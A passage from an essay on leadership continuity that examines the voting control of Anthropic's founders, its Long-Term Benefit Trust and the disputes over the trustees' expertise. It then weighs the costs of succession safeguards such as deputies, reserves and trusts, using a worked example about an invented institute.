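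Four of the seven founders form a majority and can direct the founders' block of votes. If two left, three of the remaining five could direct it, so early departures would concentrate the founders' power in fewer hands. If the founders can't reach a majority, their block generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A split among the founders could then let outside investors decide.

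KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes plans for a staggered board with three-year terms once most co-founders have left. Only some seats on a staggered board are up for election each year, so a new majority of shareholders cannot replace every director at once.

#### Changing the Trust's rules

In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the Trust to need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also kept "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic wanted a way to correct the untried structure if it had designed it badly and the trustees refused to change it.

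Critics see the same provisions as a way around the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust by acting together. Employees vote on certain matters through another special class of shares, and their votes are almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's employees could help the founders win a vote, whereas OpenAI staff who opposed the board had to threaten to resign.

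Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's governance rules. By 7 October 2026, the company had not published the agreement for its Long-Term Benefit Trust or a related voting agreement, as loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The announcement of one director, Chris Liddell, did not say who appointed him, so loops inferred by elimination that the Trust had.

#### The Trust in late 2026

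Anthropic announced in April that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that the Trust's appointees now formed a majority. Five weeks later Jay Kreps, another Trust appointee, stepped down. His seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the rules before the share sale, the chief executive broke ties. If Dario Amodei had resigned from that job in the summer, the board could have split evenly over his successor, with no chief executive to break the tie.

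The trustees' expertise is also disputed. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted only three trustees before the autumn: Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Neil Buddy Shah, who had led a global health charity. The two AI safety specialists among the original five had left. Kingston thought the Trust could represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but was weaker on the danger of losing control of AI. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. thezvi still calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

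Trustees have to understand AI safety well enough to recognise a dangerous decision before they can ask whether the directors handled it well, and Anthropic lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise it wants on the Trust. The company could answer that trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models. A central banker who has handled a crisis may judge executives better than a machine learning researcher would.

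Investors have a separate complaint. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or buy the company, and that the Trust and founders may have different interests from other shareholders. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share sale to put the structure under more pressure. The company's public purpose is one reason to accept weaker shareholder control, but nobody outside the Trust can vote out trustees who do their job badly.

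No founder's departure has yet tested the Trust. In November 2026, all seven co-founders still had a vote in the founders' company, and Dario and Daniela Amodei were still chief executive and president. The Trust looks best suited to an ordinary resignation. If it keeps its board seats filled, the directors it has chosen could appoint a successor who shares Anthropic's public purpose. A much harder test would come if those directors wanted to dismiss a founder whom the other founders and the staff supported.

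### What continuity costs

Every one of these arrangements uses money or time that could go to the mission, and each can protect something that ought to change.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What it can entrench |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board | Time to recruit and inform outsiders | Board members who choose their own successors |
| Emergency plan | A few hours a year | The named deputy, before the board considers anyone else |
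| Deputy or co-leader | A salary, or part of one | The founder's methods |
| Fixed terms | A good leader may have to go | Long-serving staff who know more than each new leader |
| Shared funder relationships | More meetings for staff and funders | Existing funders' preferences |
| Reserves and transition grants | Less money for current work | A strategy that donors no longer support |
| Coalition rules | Slower decisions and some policing | The central body or the oldest members |
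| Trust or special shares | Legal fees and weaker shareholder control | Trustees or founders |

A rough calculation can help an organisation decide which safeguards are worth paying for. Suppose a leader's departure would cost the invented institute $2 million of lost work, and a good deputy would halve the loss. If the chance of departure is 8 per cent a year, the deputy is worth $80,000 a year as insurance. If she would leave with the leader half the time, that falls to $40,000. Neither amount would cover a senior salary, so the deputy also needs a useful job of her own.

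It makes sense for a group of five to start by writing an emergency plan and bringing a second person to funder meetings, which together take a few days a year. An outside chair takes more effort but can both restrain a founder who won't leave and replace one who has left. Special shares and trusts make sense mainly for companies whose investors might otherwise change the mission.

Reserves carry the greatest risk of prolonging a bad plan. If the institute had three years' money in the bank, its new director could, without needing anyone's approval, go on producing tests that no AI company or government used. The Townsend movement's leaders similarly used vitamin sales to keep their organisation going after most of its members had left. The institute's board could limit this risk by requiring a review once the director has spent half the reserve, with closure or a merger among the options.

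Reviews can guard against entrenchment elsewhere too, but only if someone can act on the result. Anthropic's trustees face re-election every year, but the other trustees elect them, so trustees who agree with one another could stay in place for decades. A board that chooses its own members has the same problem. Either group could ask an outside body to fill one seat, but that body might then have influence over an organisation it doesn't understand.
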